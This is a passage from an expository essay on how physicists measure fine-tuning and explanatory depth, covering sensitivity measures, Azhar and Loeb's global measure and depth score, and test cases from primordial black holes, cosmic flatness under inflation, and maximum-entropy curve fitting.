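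The opposite fault is that some highly sensitive quantities do not seem tuned. *Measures of Fine Tuning* (Anderson and Castaño, 1995) gives the example of the proton's mass. It is about 10¹⁹ times smaller than the Planck mass, the scale at which gravity needs a quantum description, and physicists consider this ratio well explained.

The explanation is that the strong force, which binds quarks into protons, grows slowly stronger as the energy falls. Let α be its strength at the Planck mass M_P. To keep the calculation simple, Anderson and Castaño equate the proton's mass with the energy at which the strength reaches 1. To a first approximation, this gives

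m_p ≈ M_P exp[−(2π/b)(1/α − 1)],

where b is 7 if there are six kinds of quark. The known masses then require α to be about 0.02. Because α sits inside an exponential, an unremarkable value of it produces an extremely small mass.

The parameter in the underlying equations is the coupling g, with α = g²/4π. The sensitivity of the proton's mass m_p to g is 4π/(bα), or about 90, and its sensitivity to α is half as large. Anderson and Castaño put the sensitivity to g at roughly 100 or more. Increasing g by one per cent would make the proton about 2.4 times as heavy. By Barbieri and Giudice's threshold, the proton's mass is badly fine-tuned.

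Anderson and Castaño reply that the mass would have been very sensitive whatever its value, so it makes no sense to call the actual value tuned. The formula does give high sensitivities over a wide range of masses, about 76 for a proton a thousand times heavier and about 104 for one a thousand times lighter. The sensitivity of a − b to a, by contrast, falls from 1000 to 2 if a is 1998 instead of 1000.

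The form of the map from parameters to observables, such as a power law, an exponential or a resonance, therefore matters as well as its slope. Profumo (2026) argues in *What Naturalness Measures* that this form is the objective part of a fine-tuning claim, while the numerical measure depends on how one describes the model.

If a deep explanation is one whose outcome would survive changes in the parameters, this explanation of the proton's exact mass is shallow. But physicists admire it mainly for explaining why the proton is so light, and that outcome is much less sensitive. For any α below about 0.037, nearly twice the actual value, the proton would still be at least ten billion times lighter than the Planck mass. The same equation explains both facts, so the sensitivity of 90 for the exact mass does not measure the explanatory depth of the model as a whole.

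### Dividing by the typical sensitivity

Anderson and Castaño proposed to divide the sensitivity c by a typical value c̄ for the same model:

γ = c/c̄.

The physicist Kenneth Wilson required observables to be stable against tiny changes in the fundamental parameters. Anderson and Castaño required only that they not be "unusually unstable". A ratio near 1 means that the observable is no more sensitive at the actual parameter value than at most others.

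Anderson and Castaño derived c̄ by assuming a probability distribution for a parameter over its range. This distribution determines how likely the observable is to fall within, say, one per cent of its actual value. They defined γ as the average likelihood over the range divided by this likelihood, and c̄ follows from γ.

Real cancellations still give high values of γ. In the example of a − b, suppose b stays at 999 and a can lie anywhere between 999 and 2000. Averaging the reciprocals of the sensitivity, as in one of their simpler definitions, gives a typical sensitivity of about 3, so γ is still about 300.

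Anderson and Castaño also applied the method to a representative supersymmetric model, with these results for the Z boson's squared mass when all values of a parameter are equally likely:

| Parameter | Sensitivity c | Typical value c̄ | Ratio γ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mass shared by the partners of the force carriers | 50.8 | 9.29 | 5.47 |
| Mass shared by the spinless particles | 21.8 | 3.21 | 6.79 |
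| Strong coupling | 209 | 42.3 | 4.94 |
| Coupling of the top quark | 32.5 | 4.92 | 6.61 |

On the older measure, all four parameters exceeded the threshold of 10, and the strong coupling had by far the highest value. After the division, all four are below the threshold, and the strong coupling has the lowest ratio.

In *Naturalness and superpartner masses* (1995), Anderson and Castaño list the further choices their measure requires: the probability distribution of the parameter, the size of the interval around the observable, and the range over which to average. The range matters a great deal for the proton, where g is about 0.5. If all values of g from 0 to 1 are equally likely, their formula gives a γ of about 2, which counts as natural. If g can be as large as 2, γ is about 16. As the range shrinks towards a single point, c̄ approaches c and γ approaches 1, so any observable seems natural.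 They excluded cases with very narrow ranges for this reason.

Later physicists had similar reservations. *Focus Point Supersymmetry* accepts the distinction between sensitivity and tuning but notes that choosing a region to average over adds subjectivity. *Naturalness of electroweak physics within minimal supergravity* (2011) objects that γ falls as experimental limits tighten, which makes calculations from different years hard to compare.

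The remedy also changed the question, since Wilson's requirement was about stability, whereas γ measures how unlikely an outcome is under an assumed distribution. *Two Notions of Naturalness* (Williams 2018) argues that a statistical requirement of this kind has a different justification from the requirement that low-energy physics should not depend delicately on high-energy physics. Neither requirement is obviously about explanation, although Anderson and Castaño wanted to find the point at which supersymmetry no longer completely explains why the Z boson is light.

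### Sensitivity as lost probability or extra information

The older measure has an exact statistical meaning without any division. Fowlie and Herrera (2024), in *Precise interpretations of traditional fine-tuning measures*, compare a complicated model with an "untuned" one whose only parameter, φ, is the mass of the Z boson. In the complicated model they fix every parameter but one, also called φ, and determine that one from the measured mass.

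Before the measurement, each model spreads its probability over possible masses. Fowlie and Herrera give φ the same range in both models and make every factor of ten within it equally likely. If the complicated model has a sensitivity of Δ, a one per cent range of φ covers about a Δ per cent range of masses. The model's probability is spread Δ times more thinly there, so the measured mass was Δ times less probable in the complicated model than in the untuned one. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor:

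Bayes factor = |(φ/M_Z)(dM_Z/dφ)| = Δ.

The result assumes that the measurement is exact, which is a good approximation because experimenters know the Z boson's mass to about two parts in 100,000.

Physicists often describe a sensitivity of 100 as a tuning of one per cent. Giudice (2008) does so in *Naturally Speaking*, but notes that the measure can overestimate tuning. Fowlie and Herrera show that the percentage is literally a probability if the two models are the only candidates and were equally plausible beforehand. A sensitivity of 100 then leaves the complicated model with a probability of about one per cent. Their result also gives the old threshold of 10 a better basis than Barbieri and Giudice had, because 10 is where evidence becomes "strong" on a widely used scale for Bayes factors.

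Sensitivity also measures how much more information it takes to specify a parameter than to specify the observable directly. To make a − b equal 1 to within one per cent, one has to specify a to within a thousandth of one per cent, which takes three more decimal digits than specifying O. In general, the extra information is ln Δ nats, or log₂ Δ bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Fowlie and Herrera examine a supersymmetric model with a sensitivity to μ of about 20, which requires about 4 extra bits. Its sensitivity to another parameter exceeds 1000, which requires at least 10.

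These readings depend on their assumptions, including a choice of probabilities that Fowlie and Herrera do not necessarily recommend. For example, if the proton's mass and the strong force's coupling are given equal ranges, the Bayes factor is about 90 in favour of a model that takes the mass as a parameter over one that derives it from the strong force. But a mass could plausibly lie anywhere within twenty orders of magnitude, and the coupling perhaps within only one. With those ranges, the Bayes factor drops to 90/20, or 4.5.

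The untuned model is also a strange standard for explanation. A physicist using it could explain the Z boson's mass of 91 GeV only by saying that φ is 91 GeV. The model explains nothing despite its sensitivity of 1, whereas the theory of the strong force explains a great deal even though its sensitivity for the proton is 90.

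## Global measures: how much of a parameter's range gives the same result

The slope at a single point doesn't show how far a parameter must move before an observable changes, or how far the parameter could have moved. Azhar and Loeb built their global measure, G, from these two distances. They think G is closer than the local measure to the usual meaning of fine-tuning, in which a finite change in a parameter, small compared with the range it could have covered, greatly changes the result.

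### How to calculate G

Start at the actual parameter values p′ and move in a straight line in some direction. Stop as soon as the observable has changed by an amount comparable to its own size, that is, when

|O(p′ + v) − O(p′)| / |O(p′)| ~ 1.

The length of this step is |v|. If Δ is the distance from p′ to the edge of the allowed range in the same direction, then

G = log₁₀(Δ/|v|).

If the change occurs a thousandth of the way to the edge, G is 3. If it never occurs, |v| is set equal to Δ, and G is 0, which is its minimum. G has no maximum.

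This is the one-sided form. The two-sided form adds up the distances in the chosen direction (+) and the opposite one (−):

G = log₁₀[(Δ⁺ + Δ⁻)/(|v⁺| + |v⁻|)].

The two forms can differ substantially. Suppose a parameter ranges from 0 to 10 and its actual value is 9. Raising it has no effect, but lowering it by 0.09 doubles the observable. The one-sided G is 0 upwards and 2 downwards, while the two-sided G is about 0.96.

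In the 2021 paper, Azhar and Loeb use only the two-sided form, applying it once to each parameter and then combining the results into a depth score. They also allow a different stopping point, where the observable leaves its experimental bounds. If the observable is zero at p′, a fractional change is undefined, so they compare the change with the full distance the observable could have moved.

G is more accurate than the local measure for both the pencil and the radio. The pencil's initial tilt could have been anything up to 90 degrees either way, but it has to be within about 10⁻²³ radians of balance, so G is about 23, although the local sensitivity was only 1. If the radio's dial runs from 88 to 108 megahertz, and losing half the signal counts as a significant change, only 0.2 of the 20 megahertz is usable. G is then 2, although L was zero. The marble in the bowl has a G of 0.

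Azhar and Loeb also sort G into orders, in steps of one half. Order 0 means G is zero, Order 1 means it is above 0 and at most ½, Order 2 means it is above ½ and at most 1, and so on. Each order covers a factor of about 3.2 in the ratio of the two distances. These orders are not comparable with the local ones. Order 4 on the local scale means that a one per cent change in a parameter changes the observable by three to four per cent, while on the global scale it means that the observable changes significantly somewhere between a hundredth and a thirtieth of the way to the edge.

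G shares a weakness of the local measure, because its value depends on the direction in which the parameters change. Along a straight contour, it is also zero. Take O = a − b again, with a = 1000, b = 999 and both free to range from 0 to 2000. If both rise by the same amount, O stays at 1 all the way to the edge of the range, so G is zero. If only a changes, one unit is enough to double O or reduce it to zero, and G is 3. In 2018 Azhar and Loeb calculated G in every direction and reported the highest value, but in 2021 they calculated it only along the parameter axes.

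### Why the range has to be finite

If a parameter could be arbitrarily large, any finite step would be an infinitely small part of its range, and G would be infinite for every observable that changed at all. Effective theories avoid this problem because their limited range of validity also limits their parameters.

A final theory, with no deeper theory behind it, would have no such limit. Azhar and Loeb conclude that if a final theory has no free parameters, nothing in it is finely tuned, and if it has some, their method cannot assign a degree of tuning. For effective theories, they give a practical reason to prefer a low G. Some unknown deeper theory presumably fixes the parameters, and a model that works over a wide range of values is more likely to work with the values that theory fixes. They add that this strategy might fail. On this view, a parameter's range reflects what physicists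 expect of a theory they do not have, so two physicists with different expectations can calculate different values of G for the same equations.

Athron and Miller proposed a measure in 2007 that depends less on the range. They compare two volumes of parameter space around the actual point. In the first, every parameter stays within some factor of its actual value, say between half and twice. In the second, every observable stays within that same factor of its actual value. The tuning is the first volume divided by the second. For the pencil, doubling the initial tilt doubles the later tilt, so the ratio is 1 and there is no tuning, as they intended. But the ratio alone can only be used to compare points within one model. To compare different models, they divide it by its average over the whole parameter space, which again requires a range.

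### Two functions on which the measures disagree

Suppose a parameter p ranges from 0 to 1, and the observable is 1 on a plateau one millionth of the range wide and 0 everywhere else. The slope is zero in the middle of the plateau, so L = 0. But only a millionth of the parameter's range gives the same result, so G = 6.

A real model can also combine low sensitivity with an unlikely parameter value. Profumo's example is a model in which dark matter consists of axions, hypothetical light particles, and their abundance depends on a starting angle. The local sensitivity is only about 2, but Profumo considers the required setting improbable under any reasonable distribution.

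The opposite disagreement arises for

O = 1 + 0.5 sin(10⁶p)

on the same interval. At a point near p = 0.5 where the sine is zero, the slope is half a million and L is about 250,000. But O never leaves the band between 0.5 and 1.5, so starting from 1 it never changes by more than half. If a significant change means 80 per cent or more, the observable reaches the edge of the range without one, and G = 0.

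This zero depends heavily on what counts as an "order-one" change. If a 50 per cent change counts, O changes by that much within about 1.6 millionths on either side, and G rises to 5.5. If experiments have measured O to within one per cent, G is 7.4. The zero is therefore right only for someone who wants to explain the rough size of O, not its exact value.

The same function also shows that G does not always measure how much of the range gives the same result. The formula counts only the stretch around the actual value, up to the first significant change. But the sine returns to zero more than 300,000 times between 0 and 1, and in total about 1.3 per cent of the range gives a value of O within one per cent of 1. Counting all of these values would lower the score from 7.4 to about 1.9. Azhar and Loeb summarize their method as comparing all relevant parameter values with those "consistent with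 the phenomenon", which would include the other stretches. That summary matches the formula only when the suitable values form a single interval.

### Black holes as dark matter

The first application in the 2018 paper is to primordial black holes, hypothetical black holes that would have formed from dense patches in the early universe rather than from stars. Some physicists have proposed that they make up dark matter, the unseen matter that outweighs ordinary matter. The observational limits on this idea depend on the black holes' mass. For example, light ones would have evaporated, and heavier ones would bend the light of stars behind them.

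Azhar and Loeb assume that the masses follow a bell curve in the logarithm of mass. Their two parameters are the logarithm of the central mass, in units of the Sun's mass, and the width σ of the curve. The observable is the largest fraction of dark matter that the black holes could make up without violating the limits:

f_max = 1 / ∫ [ψ(M)/f_lim(M)] d ln M,

where ψ(M) is the bell curve, scaled to a total of 1, and f_lim(M) is the limit for black holes that all have mass M. The tightest limits dominate the integral. If half the black holes have masses at which observations allow 100 per cent, and the other half have masses at which they allow one per cent, the total cannot exceed about two per cent. A high fraction therefore requires a narrow curve centred on a gap in the limits.

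Azhar and Loeb chose a point in such a gap, with σ = 0.19 and a central mass of 10⁻⁸·⁸⁵ solar masses, about four per cent of the Moon's mass. There, black holes could make up about 56 per cent of the dark matter. The local fine-tuning reaches Order 14 in the steepest direction and is zero along the contour. For most other central masses they tried with the same σ, the highest local order was lower.

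For the global measure, they let the central mass range from 5 × 10¹⁴ grams, below which the black holes would have evaporated by now, up to 10,000 solar masses, and σ from 0.1 to 10. They counted an 80 per cent fall in the fraction, to about 11 per cent, as significant. The highest one-sided value was of Order 3, which means that in the worst direction the fraction falls by 80 per cent between a thirtieth and a tenth of the way to the edge. In some directions G was zero, but the two-sided value was at least Order 1 along every line through the point.

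The global measure counted only decreases, because the hypothesis was that black holes make up a significant fraction of dark matter, and a larger fraction would still satisfy it. An increase of 80 per cent would also have taken the fraction past 100 per cent. The local measure treats increases and decreases alike, so the two measures quantify slightly different things at the same point.

The observable in this example is unusual because it is a limit set by astronomers' measurements, not something the black holes produce. New measurements can change its tuning without any change in the theory, and the gap that Azhar and Loeb used has since closed. Sugiyama, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Microlensing constraints on Primordial Black Hole abundance with Subaru Hyper Suprime-Cam*, searched 39.3 hours of images of the Andromeda galaxy for stars that brightened briefly as a compact object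 passed in front of them, and found 12 candidates. According to *AMPM I. A Targeted Search for Asteroid Mass Primordial Black Hole Microlenses* (2026), the updated limits allow black holes above 10⁻¹⁰ solar masses to make up at most two per cent of dark matter. Those limits assume that all the candidates are false alarms. If all are genuine, Sugiyama and colleagues infer that black holes make up roughly a tenth of dark matter and have masses about 70 to 700 times greater than in the 2018 example, though this conflicts with limits from another survey.

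Azhar and Loeb expected far more tuning if one traced the black holes back to the process that formed them. Cole, Gow and colleagues (2023), in *Primordial black holes from single-field inflation*, did this for four models of inflation, using the local measure. They adjusted each model to produce the same peak in the density fluctuations, then calculated how strongly the fraction of dark matter in black holes responds to the model's most sensitive parameters. The sensitivities ranged from about 16,000 to nearly five billion. Most of this sensitivity arises before any black hole forms, because the height of the peak depends delicately on the parameters. Going from the peak to the number of black holes multiplies the sensitivity by only 22 to 38. The comparison with Order 14 is loose because the observable here is the actual fraction, not the largest permitted one, but Azhar and Loeb's expectation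 was clearly right for these models.

Primordial black holes may not always need such tuning. Profumo reports a sensitivity of only 2 to 4.5 if they formed from the collapse of domain walls, sheet-like structures that some theories predict in the early universe. Iovino and Riotto (2025), in *Are Primordial Black Holes Truly Fine-Tuned?*, dispute the need for tuning even in models of inflation. In a simplified calculation, the sensitivity is about 12 when the fluctuations are large enough to produce a useful number of black holes, and over 100 million when they are so small that practically none form. They therefore divide each sensitivity by its average over the parameter's range, much as Anderson and Castaño did for the proton, and conclude that the models are not unnatural. This average, like G, depends on where the range ends.

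### Protons in habitable halos

The second application starts from a calculation by Tegmark and colleagues. Galaxies form inside halos, which are clumps of dark matter, and a halo that is too thin or too dense is unsuitable for life. The observable is the fraction of protons that end up in halos of suitable density. It depends on the density of dark energy, ρ_Λ, and on the size of the density fluctuations in the early universe, Q.

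Azhar and Loeb derive Q from inflation, driven by a field φ whose energy density is

V(φ) = ρ_Λ + λφⁿ.

The three models have n equal to 2/3, 2 and 3, and their parameters are the logarithms of ρ_Λ and λ. In each model, λ is chosen to reproduce the observed fluctuations, and about a fifth of protons then lie in habitable halos.

The highest local fine-tuning is of Order 145 in all three models. Much of this comes from the factor |p′|, which is about 124 because ρ_Λ is close to 10⁻¹²³ in their units, and would differ in other units. For the global measure, they let ρ_Λ range from a tenth of its observed value up to 1, and λ from 10⁻¹⁰ times its inferred value up to 1. They describe the lower limits as largely illustrative. They count a fall of 90 per cent as significant but ignore increases, because they are interested in whether halos could give rise to life, and more protons in habitable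 halos would not threaten that. The highest global value is of Order 4 in all three models.

Order 4 sounds severe, but it can describe a large change in dark energy because the range is enormous. If only ρ_Λ increases, the edge is about 123 powers of ten away. On that path, a fall of 90 per cent would count as Order 4 if it took a rise in dark energy of anywhere from 17-fold to nearly 8000-fold. Few people would call such a rise a small change in circumstances, except by comparison with the whole range.

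The agreement between the three models is also less informative than it looks, because Q is proportional to the square root of λ in each of them and Azhar and Loeb set λ to give the same Q. The halo fraction therefore responds to changes in λ in the same way whatever the value of n. The models differ in how well they fit observations. Azhar and Loeb's formula for the strength of gravitational waves from inflation, relative to the density fluctuations, gives about 0.05, 0.13 and 0.24 for the three models. The upper limit at the time was 0.11, which favoured the first model, and the later limit of 0.032 that Cole and colleagues cite excludes all three. Equal tuning is therefore little help in choosing between the models, and Azhar and Loeb warn against judging a theory by these measures alone.

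### Using probabilities instead of lengths

G treats every value in a parameter's range equally. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Azhar and Loeb instead assume a probability distribution over the parameters that is zero outside some finite region. The model may also be probabilistic, giving only a probability for each result. Explaining an observation then means showing that, at the actual parameter values, the probability of a result within a small margin of the observed one is above some high threshold μ.

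To find the tuning, vary the i-th parameter while the others keep their actual values, and find the interval δᵢ around its actual value in which the probability of the observed result stays above μ. Then use the distribution over parameters to calculate Pᵢ(δᵢ), the probability that this parameter lies in the interval. The new measure is

Ḡᵢ = log₁₀[1/Pᵢ(δᵢ)].

If the model is deterministic and all parameter values are equally likely, Pᵢ(δᵢ) is the interval's share of the range, and Ḡᵢ equals the two-sided G. Other distributions can give very different results. For example, G was 6 for the plateau that spans one millionth of the range, but Ḡ is 0.3 if there is an even chance that the parameter lies on the plateau.

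Azhar and Loeb prefer lengths in their main argument because probability distributions over parameters are often hard to justify. They acknowledge that lengths need a justification too, and defend ordinary distance as simple and close to how physicists reason. But lengths give the same numbers as a uniform distribution, so using them still involves choosing how to weight the values.

The probabilistic version also mishandles related parameters. In the earlier example, a van weighs 999 kilograms when empty and 1000 when loaded with a parcel. Suppose that vans can weigh up to 2000 kilograms and parcels up to two. With the empty weight fixed at 999, the loaded weight must lie between 999 and 1001 for the parcel's weight to stay within a kilogram of its actual value. Azhar and Loeb's formula calculates the probability of that interval by averaging over all possible empty weights. The result is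 about one in a thousand, so Ḡ is 3. But given the empty weight, the loaded weight is certain to lie in the interval, which would make Ḡ zero. The formula therefore indicates a coincidence where there is none, even though the distribution it starts from includes the relationship between the two weights.

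## The depth score and its two test cases

G measures how finely an observable is tuned with respect to one parameter. Most models have several, so Azhar and Loeb combine the separate values into a single depth score,

D = 1 / [(1 + G₁)(1 + G₂) … (1 + Gₙ)],

where Gᵢ is the two-sided global fine-tuning with respect to the i-th parameter. They then apply the score to two pairs of explanations, in each of which most scientists would already have a favourite.

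### Properties of the score

No G is negative, so every factor in the denominator is at least 1 and D cannot exceed 1. D equals 1 only if the observable is insensitive to every parameter, as the marble's resting place is. If any G grows without limit, D approaches 0. The radio, with a G of 2, scores 1/3, and the pencil on its tip, with a G of about 23, scores about 1/24, or 0.04.

As tuning increases, the score falls steeply at first and then very slowly. Going from no tuning to one part in ten halves the score, but going from one part in 10²³ to one part in 10⁵² lowers it only from 0.042 to 0.019.

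If the other parameters keep their values of G, adding a parameter multiplies D by 1/(1 + G), where G is the new parameter's value. D stays the same if the observable is insensitive to the new parameter, and halves if the new parameter has a G of 1. A more complicated model can still be deeper if the added parameter lowers the G of the others. For example, a model whose single parameter has a G of 5 scores 0.17. If adding a second parameter with a G of 1 also lowers the first one's G to 1, the score rises to 0.25.

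One could add irrelevant parameters, such as stock prices, to a model of the universe without lowering its score. Azhar and Loeb reply that a modeller includes only parameters that play a role in the model, and they admit that deciding which to leave out is a matter of judgement.

A theory with no free parameters has nothing in the denominator, so it scores 1 for everything it explains. A final theory with free parameters gets no score because its G is undefined.

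Azhar and Loeb say that their formula is one of a family. One could replace each factor 1 + G with f(1 + G), where f is an increasing function. To keep the limits of 0 and 1, f(1) must also equal 1 and f must grow without bound. Azhar and Loeb chose the simplest case. They avoided listing requirements strict enough to single out one formula because they thought doing so would give "a false sense of rigor".

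For models with one parameter, the choice of f changes the scores but never the ranking. With several parameters, it can change the ranking too. For example, one model might have ten parameters, each of which could take any value in half of its range, while another has a single parameter that must be right to one part in a trillion. Under the simple formula, the first model has ten G's of 0.3 and scores 0.072. The second has one G of 12 and scores 0.077, which makes it slightly deeper. If f(1 + G) is instead 10^G, D is just the product of the usable fractions, so the first model scores about one in a thousand and the second one in a trillion. Most physicists would call only the second model finely tuned. The simple formula therefore penalizes models heavily for having many parameters, and the idea of insensitivity doesn't require such a large penalty.

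### Why flatness needs a special start

The first test concerns the geometry of space. On large scales, space today is flat or very nearly flat, so the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, or very close to it, even if its sides are billions of light years long. In general relativity, the geometry depends on the density parameter Ω, which is the actual density ρ divided by the critical density, at which space is exactly flat. Space curves like the surface of a sphere if Ω is above 1 and like a saddle if Ω is below 1.

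The equation that governs the expansion is

H² = (8πG_N/3)ρ − k/a²,

where H is the rate of expansion, a is the scale factor, which grows in proportion to the distances between galaxies, k is a constant that is zero for flat space, and G_N is Newton's gravitational constant. The speed of light is set to 1. The critical density is the value of ρ that satisfies this equation when k is zero, namely 3H²/8πG_N. Rearranging gives the fractional deviation from flatness,

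(Ω − 1)/Ω = 3k/(8πG_N ρa²).

Everything on the right is constant except ρa², so the deviation grows whenever ρa² falls. Expansion spreads ordinary matter over a larger volume, so ρ falls as 1/a³ and the deviation grows in proportion to a. The density of radiation falls faster, as 1/a⁴, because expansion also stretches its waves, which reduces their energy. The deviation therefore grows as a² while radiation dominates.

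Azhar and Loeb divide the history of the big-bang model into these two phases. They start the clock at 10⁻³⁴ seconds, roughly when inflation would have ended. Radiation dominates until about 31,000 years, and during that phase a² is proportional to time, so the deviation grows by a factor of about 10⁴⁶. Matter dominates from then until today, 13.8 billion years after the start, and the deviation grows by a further factor of about 5800. (This leaves out the recent effect of dark energy, which is far too small to matter in a calculation that spans fifty powers of ten.)

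Measurements by the Planck satellite put 1 − Ω today at 0.001 ± 0.002, so Azhar and Loeb allow a present deviation of up to 0.003 in either direction. Dividing by the total growth gives the largest initial deviation that agrees with observation:

ε ≈ 0.003/(5.7 × 10⁴⁹) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵³,

which they round to the order of 10⁻⁵². The initial value of Ω must lie within ε of 1, an interval 2ε wide. If Ω could have been anything from 0 to 10, then

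G = log₁₀(10/2ε) ≈ 53,

and D is 1/54, or about 0.02.

### What inflation does to the score

During inflation the energy density stays almost constant while space expands, so ρa² rises as a² and the deviation from flatness shrinks instead of growing. Cosmologists measure the expansion in e-folds, each of which multiplies distances by e, or about 2.7. After N e-folds the deviation is smaller by a factor of e²ᴺ, so the universe could have begun inflating with a deviation of up to e²ᴺε and still look flat today. According to *Effective field theories as a novel probe of fine-tuning of cosmic inflation* (2019), Alan Guth, who introduced inflation in 1980, proposed that space stretched by a factor of at least e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶.

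Azhar and Loeb's equations, with a maximum Ω of 10 and the unrounded ε, give these results:

| Expansion before 10⁻³⁴ seconds | Largest permitted initial deviation | G | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No inflation | 5 × 10⁻⁵³ | 53.0 | 0.019 |
| 30 e-folds | 6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 26.9 | 0.036 |
| 50 e-folds | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 58 e-folds | 0.013 | 2.6 | 0.28 |
| 60 e-folds | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 61 e-folds | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

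The score D stays low through most of the inflation needed, then jumps to 0.98 at ½ ln(1/ε), or 60.2 e-folds. At that point the permitted deviation reaches 1, and every initial Ω above 1 becomes acceptable, because (Ω − 1)/Ω is less than 1 however large Ω is. Only universes that began nearly empty, with Ω well below 1, are still excluded. Further inflation makes almost no difference, since D can't exceed 1. Rounding ε to 10⁻⁵² would lower the critical number of e-folds to 59.9 and raise the score at 60 e-folds from 0.63 to 0.98.

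The score therefore ranks inflation far above the older model, as most cosmologists do. With the same maximum Ω, however, inflation always scores higher, because any amount of it widens the interval of acceptable starting values. Only the size of the difference between the scores is informative, and that depends on giving equal weight to equal intervals of Ω. Other ways of describing the initial state would weight those intervals unequally.

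The comparison also counts only one parameter for inflation. The number of e-folds, N, is fixed separately for each calculation, although in an actual model it depends on further parameters and initial conditions. If N could be anything from 0 to 120, about half of that range would give a flat universe today. Counting N would then add a parameter with a G of 0.3 and lower the best scores from nearly 1 to about 0.77. Inflation would still score much higher than the alternative, but it might not if the parameters that determine N were also counted.

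It is less clear that cosmologists prefer inflation because of this kind of depth. Wolf and Thébault find Azhar and Loeb persuasive on this point, but *Effective field theories as a novel probe of fine-tuning of cosmic inflation* suggests that inflation would probably have fewer supporters if all it did was ease such problems. If so, cosmologists prefer inflation partly for its other successes, and the score's agreement with their preference is weaker evidence that the score captures depth.

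A defender of the older model could also outscore inflation simply by adding a law that space is exactly flat. Then k is zero, Ω is 1 at all times, and no initial density ratio remains to be tuned, so D is 1. Few people would consider this a deep explanation of flatness. D rises whenever a modeller replaces a free parameter with a fixed value, even if there is no reason for that value. Similarly, Imbert's criterion, used alone, would make every fact its own best explanation.

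### If space turns out to be slightly curved

Planck's measurement is no longer the most precise. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies and distant gas to trace the universe's expansion. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines DESI data with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and finds 1 − Ω = 0.0021 ± 0.0011. This raises the largest permitted deviation from 0.003 to 0.0032. The scores barely change if one uses only the upper limit, as Azhar and Loeb did.

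However, the new value is about two standard errors from flat, in the direction of saddle-like curvature, which could easily be chance. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) uses background radiation data from the South Pole Telescope and other instruments. Those data alone slightly favor the opposite curvature, with 1 − Ω = −0.0048 ± 0.0048, but adding DESI's data moves the result to 1.9 standard errors from flat. Chen and Zaldarriaga (2025), in *It's All Ok*, discuss saddle-like curvature as one possible way to resolve a tension between DESI's distances and the background radiation, and note that the preference for curvature goes away if dark energy is allowed to change over time.

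A confirmed detection of curvature would change the test, because models would then have to explain a particular small curvature instead of flatness. Suppose that 1 − Ω were known to lie between 0.0010 and 0.0032. Too much inflation would then lower the score, as too little does, because it would flatten space beyond the observed value. Under the same equations, the score for inflation would peak at about 0.39 near 60 e-folds, then fall to 0.17 at 65 and 0.10 at 70, because a universe that inflated for so long could remain measurably curved only if it had started almost empty. The score without inflation would be 0.018, almost unchanged.

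Inflation would still score higher than its rivals but lose most of its apparent depth, and the ranking of inflationary models would change, with long inflation falling from the best to nearly the worst. Physicists would draw related conclusions without the score. Chen and Zaldarriaga say that a detection of this size would rule out slow-roll eternal inflation, in which inflation always continues somewhere, but would be compatible with models in which our universe began as a bubble inside a larger inflating space. Sphere-like curvature would be hard to reconcile with the usual expectations of inflation.

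### Fitting a curve to random samples

The second test involves no physical theory. Someone has M numbers, drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution, and wants to know which distribution it was. Data alone can't settle this, because infinitely many distributions could have produced the same numbers. The maximum-entropy method selects one of them. It takes certain averages from the data and then, among all distributions with those averages, picks the one with the largest entropy,

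S = −∫ P(x) ln P(x) dx.

This distribution spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow, so it adds no structure beyond what they require. Biophysicists have used the method to describe networks of neurons, proteins and flocks of birds.

Azhar and Loeb draw their samples from a known distribution, the exponential P(x) = e⁻ˣ for positive x, and compare two maximum-entropy models. The one-parameter model uses only the average of x, which leads to

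P₁(x) = λ₁ exp(−λ₁x).

The best value of λ₁ is 1 divided by the sample average. This model has the same form as the distribution that produced the data. The two-parameter model also uses the average of x², and its form is

P₂(x) = (1/Z) exp(−λ₁x − λ₂x²),

where Z is whatever number makes the total probability 1.

What the models have to explain is not the list of samples but these two averages, each with a standard error that shrinks as M grows. To score the one-parameter model, Azhar and Loeb start at the best λ₁ and raise it in small steps until the model's average of x or of x² differs from the measured value by more than the standard error. They do the same downwards. The distance between the two stopping points is the usable range δλ₁, and since they set the full range of the parameter to 1,

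D = 1/[1 + log₁₀(1/δλ₁)].

For the two-parameter model they repeat this for each parameter with the other held fixed, and multiply the results. They ran the whole procedure twice, with different random numbers:

| Samples | One parameter, first run | One parameter, second run | Two parameters, first run | Two parameters, second run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.578 | 0.538 | no solution | 0.312 |
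| 1000 | 0.450 | 0.439 | no solution | 0.166 |
| 10,000 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 100,000 | 0.312 | 0.312 | no solution | no solution |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.270 | no solution | no solution |
| 10,000,000 | 0.222 | 0.228 | no solution | no solution |

The one-parameter model is preferred every time, either because it scores higher or because the other model has no solution. Azhar and Loeb count this as a success, since the samples came from an exponential.

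### Why the larger model so often fails

In eight of the twelve cases, no distribution of the two-parameter form has the measured averages. This is because, when λ₂ is positive, P₂ is the part of a bell curve to the right of zero, and the variance of such a curve is always less than the square of its mean, as Petrella (2025) proved in *The Maximal Variance of Unilaterally Truncated Gaussian and Chi Distributions*. The variance approaches that limit as the peak of the bell moves further to the left of zero and the remaining tail approaches an exponential. λ₂ cannot be negative, because the curve would then rise without limit at large x.

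For an exponential distribution, the variance equals the square of the mean, so the true distribution lies on the boundary of what the two-parameter model can represent. Random variation puts roughly half of all large samples outside that boundary, and more data does not reduce this fraction.

These failures also depend on Azhar and Loeb's stricter requirement for the two-parameter model, which must match the average of x² exactly, while the one-parameter model only has to match it to within the standard error. The two models are the same when λ₂ is zero, so under the looser requirement the two-parameter model could have matched the data in every case where the one-parameter model did. The missing entries therefore do not show that the two-parameter model describes the data badly.

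The four cases with a solution allow a fairer comparison, but the outcome was largely predictable. An extra parameter that matters can only lower D here, because it does not reduce the tuning of λ₁. With 10,000 samples, λ₁ can vary over a range of about 0.02 in either model before the averages leave their error bars, which contributes a factor of 1/2.7 to D. In the two-parameter model, λ₂ can vary over only about 0.0045, which contributes a further factor of 1/3.35 and lowers D to 0.11.

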